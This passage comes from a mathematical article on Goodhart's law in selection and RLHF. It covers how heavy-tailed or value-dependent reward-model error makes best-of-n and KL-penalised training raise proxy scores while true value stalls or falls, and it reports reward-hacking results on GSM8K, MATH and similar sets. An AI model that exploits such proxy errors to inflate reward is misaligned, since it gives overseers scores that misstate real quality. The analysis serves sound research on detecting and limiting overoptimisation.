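| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x^(−3) | 1 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

For a normal distribution, splitting the total across draws is ten billion times more likely than getting it all from one given draw. For a power law, the single large draw is about 16 times more likely than a split, and for an exponential the two are equally likely. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas describe the same change for tails that fall like exp(−x^c), where the more likely route switches at c = 1.

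If the error has the heavier tail, then among candidates with extreme scores the single large term is nearly always the error. Their true values are then close to a random sample from the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 5, which requires four things:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, so that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

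It follows that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to the baseline, E[V], as t grows. Their proof also assumes that V has a density, though they suspect this assumption is unnecessary. They included this theorem and the next to show that heavy tails also cause trouble outside KL-penalised training.

Selection changes the probability of a true value v by a factor that is, up to rescaling, Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t). The proof then uses a boundary h(t) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h)/P(X > t) tends to 1. For the power law above, h = √t works. At t = 10,000, the boundary is 100 and the ratio is 1.03. The boundary divides the true values into four regions.

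1. **V below −h.** Few candidates are this bad, and Q is less than 1 here, which makes them rarer still.
2. **V between −h and h.** Q is close to 1 throughout the region, so the distribution of V keeps its shape. Nearly all selected candidates come from here.
3. **V between h and t − h.** To reach t, the error must also exceed h, so the sum has two large terms. That is so unlikely under a heavy tail that the region contributes nothing in the limit, even though V can be almost as large as t.
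4. **V above t − h.** Here the true value reaches the threshold with little help from the error. The fourth condition makes such candidates too rare to affect the average.

The average of V over the four regions therefore approaches its average without selection.

The requirement p > 1 is needed because candidates in the last region are rare but have extremely high true value. Suppose P(V > t) falls like t^(−a) and P(X > t) like t^(−b), with a > b. Candidates that pass because their true value is high make up about t^(b − a) of those selected, and each has a true value of about t, so together they add about t^(1 − (a − b)) to the average. If a exceeds b by more than 1, this contribution goes to zero as t grows. If a exceeds b by less than 1, expected true value grows without limit, even though almost every selected candidate passes because of a large error.

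The theorem is about thresholds, but it extends to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all possible candidates that score higher. The expected true value under best-of-n is therefore E[V | U > t] averaged over t, where t is the runner-up's score. As n grows, the runner-up's score exceeds any fixed level, so best-of-n has the same limit as the threshold rule.

### When expected true value grows without limit

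Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues gives the opposite result. If X and V are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit, however light or heavy the tail of V is.

To prove it, pick any level c and compare the selected candidates with V below c to those with V above c + 1. The first group needs an error above t − c. For the second, an error above t − c − 1 is always enough. The odds of the first group against the second are therefore at most

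P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1) · 1/P(V > c + 1),

which tends to 0. The low group cannot drag the average down by being very bad either, because selection never makes its average worse than it was in the base distribution. The average true value of the selected candidates eventually exceeds c, and c was arbitrary.

Exponential error fails the last condition because its ratio stays at a fixed number below 1, and its tail is too light for Theorem 5. It produces a plateau. With rate λ, the factor Q(v) is exactly e^(λv) for every v below t, so raising t does not change the relative weights of two candidates whose true values are both below t. If the average of e^(λV) is finite, expected true value approaches E[V·e^(λV)]/E[e^(λV)] as t rises. For standard normal V and λ = 1 this limit is 1.0, and harder selection cannot raise expected true value above it. Because the exponential density is log-concave,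 expected true value never falls as t rises.

Theorem 6 describes only the limit, so the expected true value can still dip on the way there, which log-concavity rules out. The theorem's condition on the ratio also matters more than it appears to. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Kwa and Thomas show that a jump of any fixed size k can replace the 1, but warn that the limit may not exist when the tails are irregular. For example, let V be standard normal and let X take only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probability proportional to x^(−x). This tail falls faster than any exponential, yet E[V | U ≥ 48] is about 16 and E[V | U ≥ 52] is almost exactly 0. The most likely way to pass a threshold of 48 is with an error of 32 and a true value of 16, while the most likely way to pass 52 is with an error of 64 and an ordinary true value. The same drop occurs before every later power of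 two.

### Correlation among the selected is a different quantity

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how independent error affects the correlation between U and V among the top fraction α of scores. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation falls to zero and a strong one when it turns negative. We can't tell from either whether the selected candidates are better than unselected ones.

When the true value and the error are both normal, the correlation between score and true value among the selected falls to zero as the selected fraction α shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln(1/α)). As the threshold rises, the selected scores bunch together just above it, but their true values stay almost as spread out as before, so the small differences in score are a poor guide to differences in true value. The average true value of the selected group still grows without limit.

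If the true value is uniform on [0, 1] and the error is exponential with rate λ, the proxy and the true value are uncorrelated among selected items once the threshold passes 1. Raising the threshold further leaves the average true value at 1 − 1/λ + 1/(e^λ − 1), which is above the unselected average of 1/2 for every λ.

The correlation turns negative when the true value is uniform and the error has a power-law density proportional to x^(−β), with β > 3. For a high threshold t, the average score of selected candidates with true value v is

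t + (t − v)/(β − 2),

which is higher for smaller v. A worse candidate needs a larger error to pass, and a power-law error that has cleared a higher bar tends to overshoot it by more. When the error is small relative to the true value, the correlation can get as low as −1/2, near β = 4. Even then, the selected candidates are better than average, as they must be under independence.

If the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the selected, at least one stricter threshold would give a lower expected true value than the current one.

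Another of their theorems assumes that the true value and the error have power-law densities, with exponents γ and β respectively, both above 3. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The table shows the limits of the correlation beside those of the expected true value. For power laws, the limits of the expected true value follow from the comparison of tails above.

| True value | Error | Correlation among the selected | Expected true value |
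|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls slowly to 0 | Grows without limit |
| Uniform | Exponential | Exactly 0 past a certain threshold | Stays at a plateau above baseline |
| Uniform | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then returns to baseline |
| Power law, γ < β | Power law | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit |
| Power law, γ − β between 0 and 1 | Power law | Approaches 0 from above | Grows without limit |
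| Power law, γ − β above 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Returns to baseline |

The fifth row differs from the published theorem, in which the correlation is negative whenever γ − β is between 0 and 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the theorem's constant C is positive, but their formula makes C negative whenever γ − β is below 1, which makes the correlation positive. For example, C is about −0.19 when γ = 4 and β = 3.5.

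They had no theorem for uniform true value with log-normal error. Their numerical calculations suggested that expected true value rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level, though they cautioned that the numbers might be unreliable. The second rise is probably a numerical error. By Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, expected true value must return to 1/2 in the limit, because the true value is bounded and log-normal error is subexponential. For the spread they used, the advantage that extra true value gives in passing the threshold grows until the threshold is around 3 and then shrinks, so expected true value has a single peak of about 0.85.

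### Should we never select more than the top half?

From these results El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value before selection, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

For a correlation of ρ = 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%, and for ρ = 0.99, at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require ρ = 0.99995.

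We can check the rule by computing expected true value directly for ρ = 0.9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the size of the error as if a uniform variable on [0, 1] had variance 1, but its variance is 1/12. In the table, we correct the scale of the error so that the correlation is 0.9, and we use β = 3.5 for the power law.

| Share kept | Normal V and error (standard deviations of V above average) | Uniform V, exponential error | Uniform V, power-law error |
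|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 3.03 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Stopping at the top 49% is a mistake in all three cases. With normal error there is no reason to stop, and with exponential error going past the plateau wastes effort but does no other harm. With power-law error we should stop at about the top 10%, and even the top 1% is better than the top 49%.

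The rule fails partly because of the variance. In the exponential case, the plateau begins where the threshold reaches the maximum true value. With the right variance, that happens at about the top 14%, whereas the rule gives 49%. But no correction like this would give a general rule, because the correlation doesn't determine the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves found a case, with power laws for both quantities, where the correlation among the selected turned negative only at around the top 1 in 4 million. The rule would have stopped selection at the top 1 in 256.

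In a separate test, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with independent true values and errors, for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each n. The true value was either normal or Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The error had a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between the proxy and the true value was 0.89. By the rule of thumb, we should keep at least the top half, which corresponds to n of about 2.

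With normal error, the winner's true value rose over the whole simulated range. With log-normal error, or Student t error with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it started to decline at around 100 to 1,000 draws in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, it peaked at around 100,000 draws, at the edge of the simulated range. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never achieved a clear gain. With 100 trials, the average true value has a standard error of about 0.2, so the positions of the peaks are approximate, but they are well above two draws.

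Kwa and colleagues read the declines as agreeing with Theorem 5, but one of the five combinations does not meet its conditions. Student t with 10 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, heavier than a log-normal tail. When the true value has that distribution and the error is log-normal, extreme scores eventually come from extreme true values, and expected true value must rise again and grow without limit. This rise begins at an n far beyond the simulated range, so the decline is what matters when choosing among a few thousand candidates.

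## What changes when the error depends on the true value?

If the error is independent of the true value, it has the same distribution among excellent candidates as among terrible ones. Without independence, some kinds of candidate can have larger errors than others, and hard selection favours those kinds. Candidates with extreme scores then differ from the ordinary candidates on which people checked the score, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as the extremal effect. Independence also guarantees that selection never does worse than baseline. Without it, selection can do worse even when the tails are light.

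### What independence adds to a definition

Any score U can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X = U − V is the error, even if the score is unrelated to the true value. In that case, each extra unit of true value lowers the error by one unit on average, so Cov(V, X) = −Var(V). Assuming that V and X are independent excludes this case, because the score must then be the full true value plus independent noise.

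Critics therefore object that the reassuring theorems depend entirely on the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. A misspecified score might follow the true value among ordinary candidates for reasons that no longer apply among extreme ones, in which case the error can't usefully be treated as noise.

Kwa and Thomas accept that independence is a very strong assumption, but say they wanted to isolate the regressional effect named in the title of *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. They also think the split into V and X is natural in some cases, such as when the score omits an additive part of the true value, or includes an extra part that rewards tricks that fool the overseer. These points explain why they made the assumption, but give no reason to expect a particular reward model to satisfy it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang doubt that independence holds for algorithms that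 change their environment, such as recommender systems.

Requiring only that the error average zero at every true value, E[X | V] = 0, is not enough, even with light tails. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote.

### Unbiased errors with light tails

In the footnote's example, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Kwa and colleagues state that expected true value then tends to 0 as the threshold t rises. If an error with tails this light were independent of V, expected true value would instead grow without limit.

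As the threshold t rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates tends to 1. A candidate outside the band has no error, so it passes only if V itself reaches t, and the probability of that falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). A candidate inside the band with true value v needs an error of at least t − v, and the probability of that falls only like exp(−(t − v)²/8). At high thresholds, nearly all selected candidates therefore come from the band. Within the band, an extra unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing by about e^(t/4), so the selected candidates concentrate near the upper edge, at V = 1. Along the way, expected true value rises to about 0.74 at t = 1.1, falls to 0.31 at t = 3.5, and rises again to 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100.

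The footnote's main point still holds after the correction, because expected true value stays bounded. The result is worse if the noisy band instead covers true values from −3 to −1 and nothing else changes.

| Threshold t | Share selected | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.057% | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.011% | −1.3 |

As t rises further, expected true value approaches −1, the upper edge of the new band. Hard selection therefore pushes expected true value below the baseline, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed and the correlation between score and true value is 0.78 before selection.

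### Thicker tails at worse values

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited. In their example V is never positive, and −V is exponential with mean 1, so the average without selection is −1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value. Half the time it equals a fixed negative number, and otherwise it follows a power law whose tail depends on V:

P(X > x | V = v) falls like x^(−(3 + 1/(1 − v))).

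The exponent is 4 when v = 0 and approaches 3 as v becomes very negative, so the worst candidates have the thickest tails. Among candidates that pass a high threshold t, the weight on true value v is proportional to e^v · t^(−1/(1 − v)), apart from factors that hardly depend on v. The first factor makes very bad candidates rare, and the second favours them because of their thicker tails. The product is largest at

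v = 1 − √(ln t),

which goes to minus infinity as t grows.

But it does so extremely slowly. If the error has variance 1, about 1 candidate in 40,000 scores at least 10, and these candidates have an average true value of about −1.1, hardly worse than no selection. At a threshold of a million, which fewer than 1 candidate in 10²⁰ would reach, the typical true value is only around −3. The theorem shows that fixing the mean and variance of the error at every true value is not enough to limit the damage, but in this example nobody could draw enough candidates to see much of it.

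El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case where the error comes to depend on the true value more naturally. A recommender shows a user one item per round and adjusts the next item based on the user's feedback. Meanwhile, the user's taste drifts towards what they have seen. The true value is the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds, and the proxy is the same total for a user whose taste drifts less. They drew 100,000 settings for how far the recommender moves after each response, and the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8 across those settings.

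The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any setting was 56,539. The formula makes satisfaction rise very steeply when an item almost exactly matches the user's taste, so the top-scoring setting probably tracked the imagined user closely and missed the real one. This is one winner from one set of draws, so we can't infer from it what selection would achieve on average.

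### When the average error changes with the true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two particular cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X, and c for their covariance. Then for large thresholds m,

E[V | U ≥ m] ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

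When c = 0, this fraction is the same as for independent normal error. When c = −a, the useless score from before, it is zero. It is negative only if c < −a, which requires the error to have a larger variance than the true value, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in absolute value. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and the winner of best-of-100 has an average true value of about −0.89.

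Majka and El-Mhamdi assume a > b, which excludes a negative slope. Expected true value then grows without limit while the correlation among the selected falls to zero, as with independent normal error. They call this combination "benign" and conclude that when both the true value and the error have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect.

That conclusion is too broad. Joint normality makes the regression curve a straight line, so the same relation holds at extreme and ordinary scores, and the extremal effect cannot occur. Even a negative slope would be visible in the correlation before selection. In the shifted-band example, the error has light tails, a smaller variance than V and zero covariance with V. Hard selection still does harm because the spread of the error depends on V, even though its average does not.

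They also report that a negative covariance improves the expected true value and a positive one reduces it. This is correct for candidates that pass the same threshold, but covariance also changes how many candidates pass. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the order reverses if we compare equal selected fractions:

| Covariance of V and X | Slope per unit of threshold | Expected true value in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
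| −0.3 | 0.78 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 2.39 |

Someone who keeps the best 1% of candidates, or the best of n, would prefer the positive covariance.

The second case has a heavy-tailed error. V is exponential with mean 1. Given V = v, the quantity (X/η)^k − 1 is exponential with rate v, where η is the smallest possible error. A candidate with a true value near zero therefore tends to have a huge error. Averaged over all candidates, the error follows a Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = (η/x)^k, so a larger k means a lighter tail. As m grows,

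E[V | U ≥ m] ≈ (η/m)^k.

As m rises, the expected true value falls from 1 towards 0, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when k is larger, and Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that lighter tails make the overoptimisation worse.

The effect again comes from comparing equal thresholds. At a high threshold the error makes up almost the whole score, so the selected fraction is also about (η/m)^k. For any k, the expected true value is therefore about equal to the selected fraction. Changing k stretches or compresses the error scale but doesn't change which candidates have the largest errors. If we ranked candidates by error alone, the best-of-n winner would have an average true value of exactly 2/(n + 1) for every k. In this example, the harm arises because low true values go with large errors.

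### A race between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies dependent error to questions with right and wrong answers. Right and wrong answers have separate score distributions, which may differ in shape.

Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. Among n answers, about np are right and n(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n returns a right answer exactly when the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. For large n, whether this happens depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers.

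Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the highest of many independent draws, to determine which of the two maxima is larger. After suitable rescaling, the distribution of such a maximum approaches one of three standard forms, depending mainly on whether the upper tail is light, heavy or cut off at a finite value. By comparing the location and spread of the two maxima, they prove that accuracy tends to 1, to 0, or to some value in between.

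The odds used for threshold selection lead to the same three outcomes. Among answers that score at least t, the odds of a right answer are

p/(1 − p) · P(U ≥ t | right) / P(U ≥ t | wrong).

Accuracy tends to 1 if the ratio of the two tail probabilities grows without limit, and to 0 if the ratio tends to 0. Best-of-n has the same limit as the threshold rule. Under independence the ratio is always at least 1, so accuracy cannot fall below p, but with separate distributions the ratio can be less than 1.

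Yano and colleagues expect the in-between limit to be very rare in practice, because with normal scores it occurs only when the two distributions are identical. But it is common with other distributions. Independent exponential error produces a plateau, and independent power-law error returns accuracy to p, so both are in-between cases.

The start of the curve depends on ordinary scores. With two draws, accuracy is

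p² + 2p(1 − p) · P(a right answer outscores a wrong one),

which exceeds p exactly when a random right answer beats a random wrong one more than half the time. Combining the first step with the limit gives four phases. For normal scores, the means decide the first step and the standard deviations decide the limit:

| Accuracy from n = 1 to n = 2 | Limit | Typical course | Condition for normal scores |
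|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1 | Keeps improving | Right answers have the higher mean and the larger spread |
| Falls | 1 | Falls, then recovers | Right answers have the lower mean and the larger spread |
| Rises | 0 | Rises, then collapses | Right answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread |
| Falls | 0 | Keeps falling | Right answers have the lower mean and the smaller spread |

The first step and the limit do not generally determine how accuracy changes between them, but they do for normal scores with different spreads. The logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities is a quadratic function of the score, so the probability that an answer is right changes direction at most once as the score rises. Accuracy never has more turning points than this regression curve, so it also changes direction at most once as n grows.

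Even when the top-scoring answer is almost sure to be right for large enough n, the failure rate falls slowly as n grows. A perfect judge fails only if all n answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^n if each is right with probability p, so its failure rate falls exponentially. With normal scores and a larger spread for right answers, Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls roughly as n^(−k), where k = (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1 and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. If σ_c is 20% larger than σ_w, k is 0.44, so ten times as many draws cut the failure rate by a factor of about 2.8, or somewhat more once slower-changing factors are included.

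### When does the collapse begin?

In the third phase, accuracy rises and then collapses. To estimate the turning point, Yano and colleagues approximate the highest of n normal scores by μ + σ√(2 ln n) and ask when the wrong answers catch up:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).

The solution is

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. The formula is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations, and halving it to 0.15 would raise n* to about 4.5 billion.

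They describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, and not as the exact n with the highest accuracy, although they report that it matched the best n in their simulations. It does not always match. Suppose half the answers are right, wrong answers have mean score 0 and standard deviation 1, and right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.7. The exact best-of-n formula gives:

| Draws n | Accuracy |
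|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.77 |
| 260 | 0.68 |
| 3,400 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |

Accuracy peaks at about 14 draws, far earlier than n*. Wrong answers catch up with right ones at about 3,400 draws, far later than n*, partly because √(2 ln n) overstates the average highest value of n standard normal draws. For n = 260, it gives 3.3, while the true average is about 2.8. The peak comes well before this crossover because accuracy starts to fall while the selected answer is still right most of the time.

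The score in this example is unbiased and its error is normal for both kinds of answer, yet accuracy tends to zero.

### What real reward-model scores show

To test the theory on real answers, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from GSM8K, the MATH set of competition problems, the formal proof set MiniF2F and the programming set CodeContests. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers estimated best-of-n accuracy for each n from 1,000 simulated draws.

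They give summary statistics for 18 combinations of a reward model with a set of answers. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both were true of 70.8% of individual problems, which is the condition for a rise and then a collapse. By subtraction, the conditions for steady improvement held in about 18% of problems, for steady decline in about 10%, and for a fall followed by recovery in 1.4%.

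If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually collapse on about four problems in five. Within the tested range, overall accuracy kept rising for the four reward models in the table below. The last three columns cover only the problems where reward hacking occurs under the paper's classification.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Hacking subset, n = 32 | Hacking subset, n = 8,192 | Hacking subset, n = 8,192 with early stopping |
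|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

A fall within the subset is expected because of how the subset is defined. The figures for n = 8,192 also come from only 10,000 stored answers per problem, so each problem's result depends heavily on whether its few highest-scoring answers are right. The results for all problems are a better guide to how much the collapse matters overall, and across all problems the gains outweighed the losses.

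The normal theory probably predicts too many collapses partly because a larger variance doesn't always mean a heavier upper tail. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail, so much of their extra variance may come from terrible answers whose very low scores don't affect best-of-n. The normal distribution also fits poorly. On MATH answers from the language model Pythia-12B, scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it passed a fit test for 45% of right-answer distributions and 23% of wrong-answer distributions. For right answers scored by another reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, it passed in 47% of cases, while a skewed version of Student's t passed in 81%.

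Some collapses may also require more draws than is practical. Putting the summary statistics into the formula gives an n* of about 4 for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B on MATH answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The formula gives an n* in the billions or higher for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K answers from the same language model.

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. After each new answer, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and assumes the component with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops sampling once it has drawn at least 32 answers, the lower component has the larger spread, and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of answers drawn. With a limit of 8,192 answers, the rule reduced sampling by between 21% and 32% for the four reward models in the table and changed overall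 accuracy by less than one percentage point.

On the hacking subset, early stopping reduced the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the subset was 16.3% at n = 256 without early stopping, and 7.9% with the early-stopping rule and a budget of 8,192. The rule must often have stopped too late or not at all, as we would expect, because its formula can put the turning point well after the peak.

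Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence between the error and the true value explains why optimising a reward model lowered true value in earlier experiments, because the reward models they themselves examined had light-tailed scores. They suggest that high-error outputs may have features that raise the reward model's score but that people dislike.

### Which dependence is safe?

A condition on how the error depends on the true value can rule out harm, which a condition on the tails alone cannot do. Suppose, for any two true values, the higher one becomes more likely relative to the lower one as the score rises. Then the regression curve never falls and harder selection cannot lower expected true value, as with independent log-concave error. Many errors that depend on the true value also meet this condition.

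In some cases, the scores have heavy tails. Suppose half the answers are right, right answers score above x with probability x^(−2), and wrong answers do so with probability x^(−3), for x ≥ 1. Among answers that score at least t, the share of right ones is t/(t + 1), which rises from 50% at t = 1 to 91% at t = 10 and approaches 100% as t grows. Raising the threshold always helps here, whereas with the normal scores in the earlier example it eventually leaves almost no right answers.

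## Why can a KL penalty fail to contain a heavy-tailed reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself, whereas thresholds and best-of-n only choose among a fixed model's outputs. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a base model's outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Since the reward model always has some error, they usually include the KL penalty described earlier. Kwa and colleagues ask whether this penalty protects the true value, and find that the answer depends on the upper tail of the reward.

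### The penalised objective

A policy is a language model's distribution over outputs. Let Q be the base policy for some prompt and P the trained one. Training tries to maximise

E_P[U] − β·KL(P‖Q),

where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Some training programs adjust β as they go, to hold the KL divergence near a target. The reward model learned from outputs like those of Q, so its scores should be most reliable there, and developers hope that the penalty keeps P in that region.

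The optimum, when there is one, is the base policy tilted with λ = 1/β. Call it P*, and write its tilting factor as exp(U/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under Q. For any other policy P, log(P/Q) equals log(P/P*) + U/β − log Z. Averaging this over P and rearranging gives

E_P[U] − β·KL(P‖Q) = β·log Z − β·KL(P‖P*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the penalised objective is at most β·log Z, and P* achieves this maximum. But if U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so P* does not exist and the penalised objective has no upper limit.

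### Theorem 1: moving a little probability a long way

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed reward distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

Suppose a reward above a high threshold t has base probability p. P raises this probability to c/t, where c is a chosen constant, by multiplying the probabilities of all rewards above t by the same factor. It scales the other probabilities down slightly so that the total stays at one.

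1. The mean rises by (c/t − p) times the gap between the average reward above t and the average reward at or below t. The upper average exceeds t and the lower one is at most μ, so the rise is at least (c/t − p)·(t − μ). Because the mean is finite, t·p tends to 0 as t grows, and this lower bound tends to c.
2. The density changes by one constant factor above t and another below it, so the divergence is (c/t)·log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)). For large t, c/t exceeds p, which makes the second term negative. The first term is at most (c/t)·log(1/p), because c/t is below 1.
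3. A heavy tail means that for every a > 0, p is larger than e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then log(1/p) is less than at, and the divergence is less than ca. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence tends to 0.
4. Nothing restricts c, so we can pick it larger than M − μ and then raise t until the divergence is below ε.

Suppose the reward follows the power law P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1, with t = 10⁶ and c = 100. Under the base distribution, a reward above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. The construction raises this to 1 in 10,000, a factor of 10¹⁴. Rewards above a million average 1.5 million, so the mean rises by about 150. The log of the factor is 32 nats, but KL divergence averages over all outputs, and only 1 in 10,000 is made more likely by this factor, so the total KL divergence is about 0.003 nats.

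The KL divergence is roughly c·log(1/p)/t, so it approaches zero as t grows only if log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. The table gives the KL divergence from raising the probability of a reward above t to 100/t, which increases the mean reward by about 100 or more in every row.

| Upper tail of the reward | Cost at t = 10⁶ (nats) | Cost at t = 10⁹ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x^(−3) | 0.003 | 0.000005 |
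| Log-normal (log of the reward is standard normal) | 0.009 | 0.00002 |
| exp(−√x) | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard normal | 50 million | 50 billion |

Increasing β doesn't contain a heavy-tailed reward. With the power law and β = 10,000, the construction gains 150 in reward and incurs a penalty of 31. With the same β, t = 10⁹ and c = 10⁵, it gains 150,000 and incurs a penalty of 52. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post with the same results, therefore describes the objective as unbounded.

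*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a finite number of draws. A selector picks the largest of n draws with probability proportional to 1/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. A KL divergence also measures how strongly the choice depends on the draws, by comparing their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. If each draw exceeds x with probability exp(−√x) and the selector picks the largest with probability exactly 1/log n, this divergence stays below 1 nat, but the average selected value rises from about 8 at n = 100 to 17 at a million and 31 at 10¹², compared with 2 without selection. The paper proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily.

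### Theorem 2: what a light tail guarantees

By Theorem 2, if a quantity is light-tailed under Q, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the quantity's mean, and any rise in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

We can get an explicit limit from the identity for the penalised objective. Put any quantity V with base mean μ in place of U, and write s for 1/β. Because KL(P‖P*) is never negative,

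E_P[V] − μ ≤ ( KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(s(V − μ))] ) / s

for every s > 0. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, the log term is s²σ²/2. The right-hand side is then smallest at s = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

E_P[V] − μ ≤ σ√(2·KL(P‖Q)).

Mroueh states this bound for every sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose log term is at most s²σ²/2 for all s. The power-law reward in the worked example has a standard deviation of 0.87 and rose by 150 at a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. A normal reward with the same standard deviation could rise by at most 0.07 at that divergence.

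For rewards with exponential-like tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For an exponential reward with mean 1, the bound is √(2·KL) + KL, which is still only about 0.08 at a divergence of 0.003 nats.

The bound applies to any policy at the given divergence, regardless of how the policy was produced. It therefore needs no convergence assumption, and Mroueh stresses that no better training algorithm can beat it. He suggests that a base model with heavier reward tails would raise the bound. That would allow more true value if the heavy tail came from the true value, but if it comes from the error, only the proxy score can rise further.

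Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact formula for the gain at the optimum. It follows from averaging log(P*/Q) = U/β − log Z once over P* and once over Q, then subtracting:

gain in U = β·( KL(P*‖Q) + KL(Q‖P*) ).

They say this disproves the belief that reward grows with the square root of the divergence. It doesn't for normal rewards, because both divergences equal σ²/(2β²) and the formula again gives σ√(2·KL). They also say the formula puts no restriction on the reward distribution, but it requires Z to be finite, which excludes heavy tails.

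Theorem 2 needs a slightly stronger condition than Kwa and colleagues' definition of a light tail. The average of e^(sV) must be finite for some s > 0. Some distributions with ever longer gaps between their possible values fail this condition, even though they aren't heavy-tailed by that definition.

### Theorem 3: from rewards to tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To extend Theorem 1 to language models, we need next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution of rewards.

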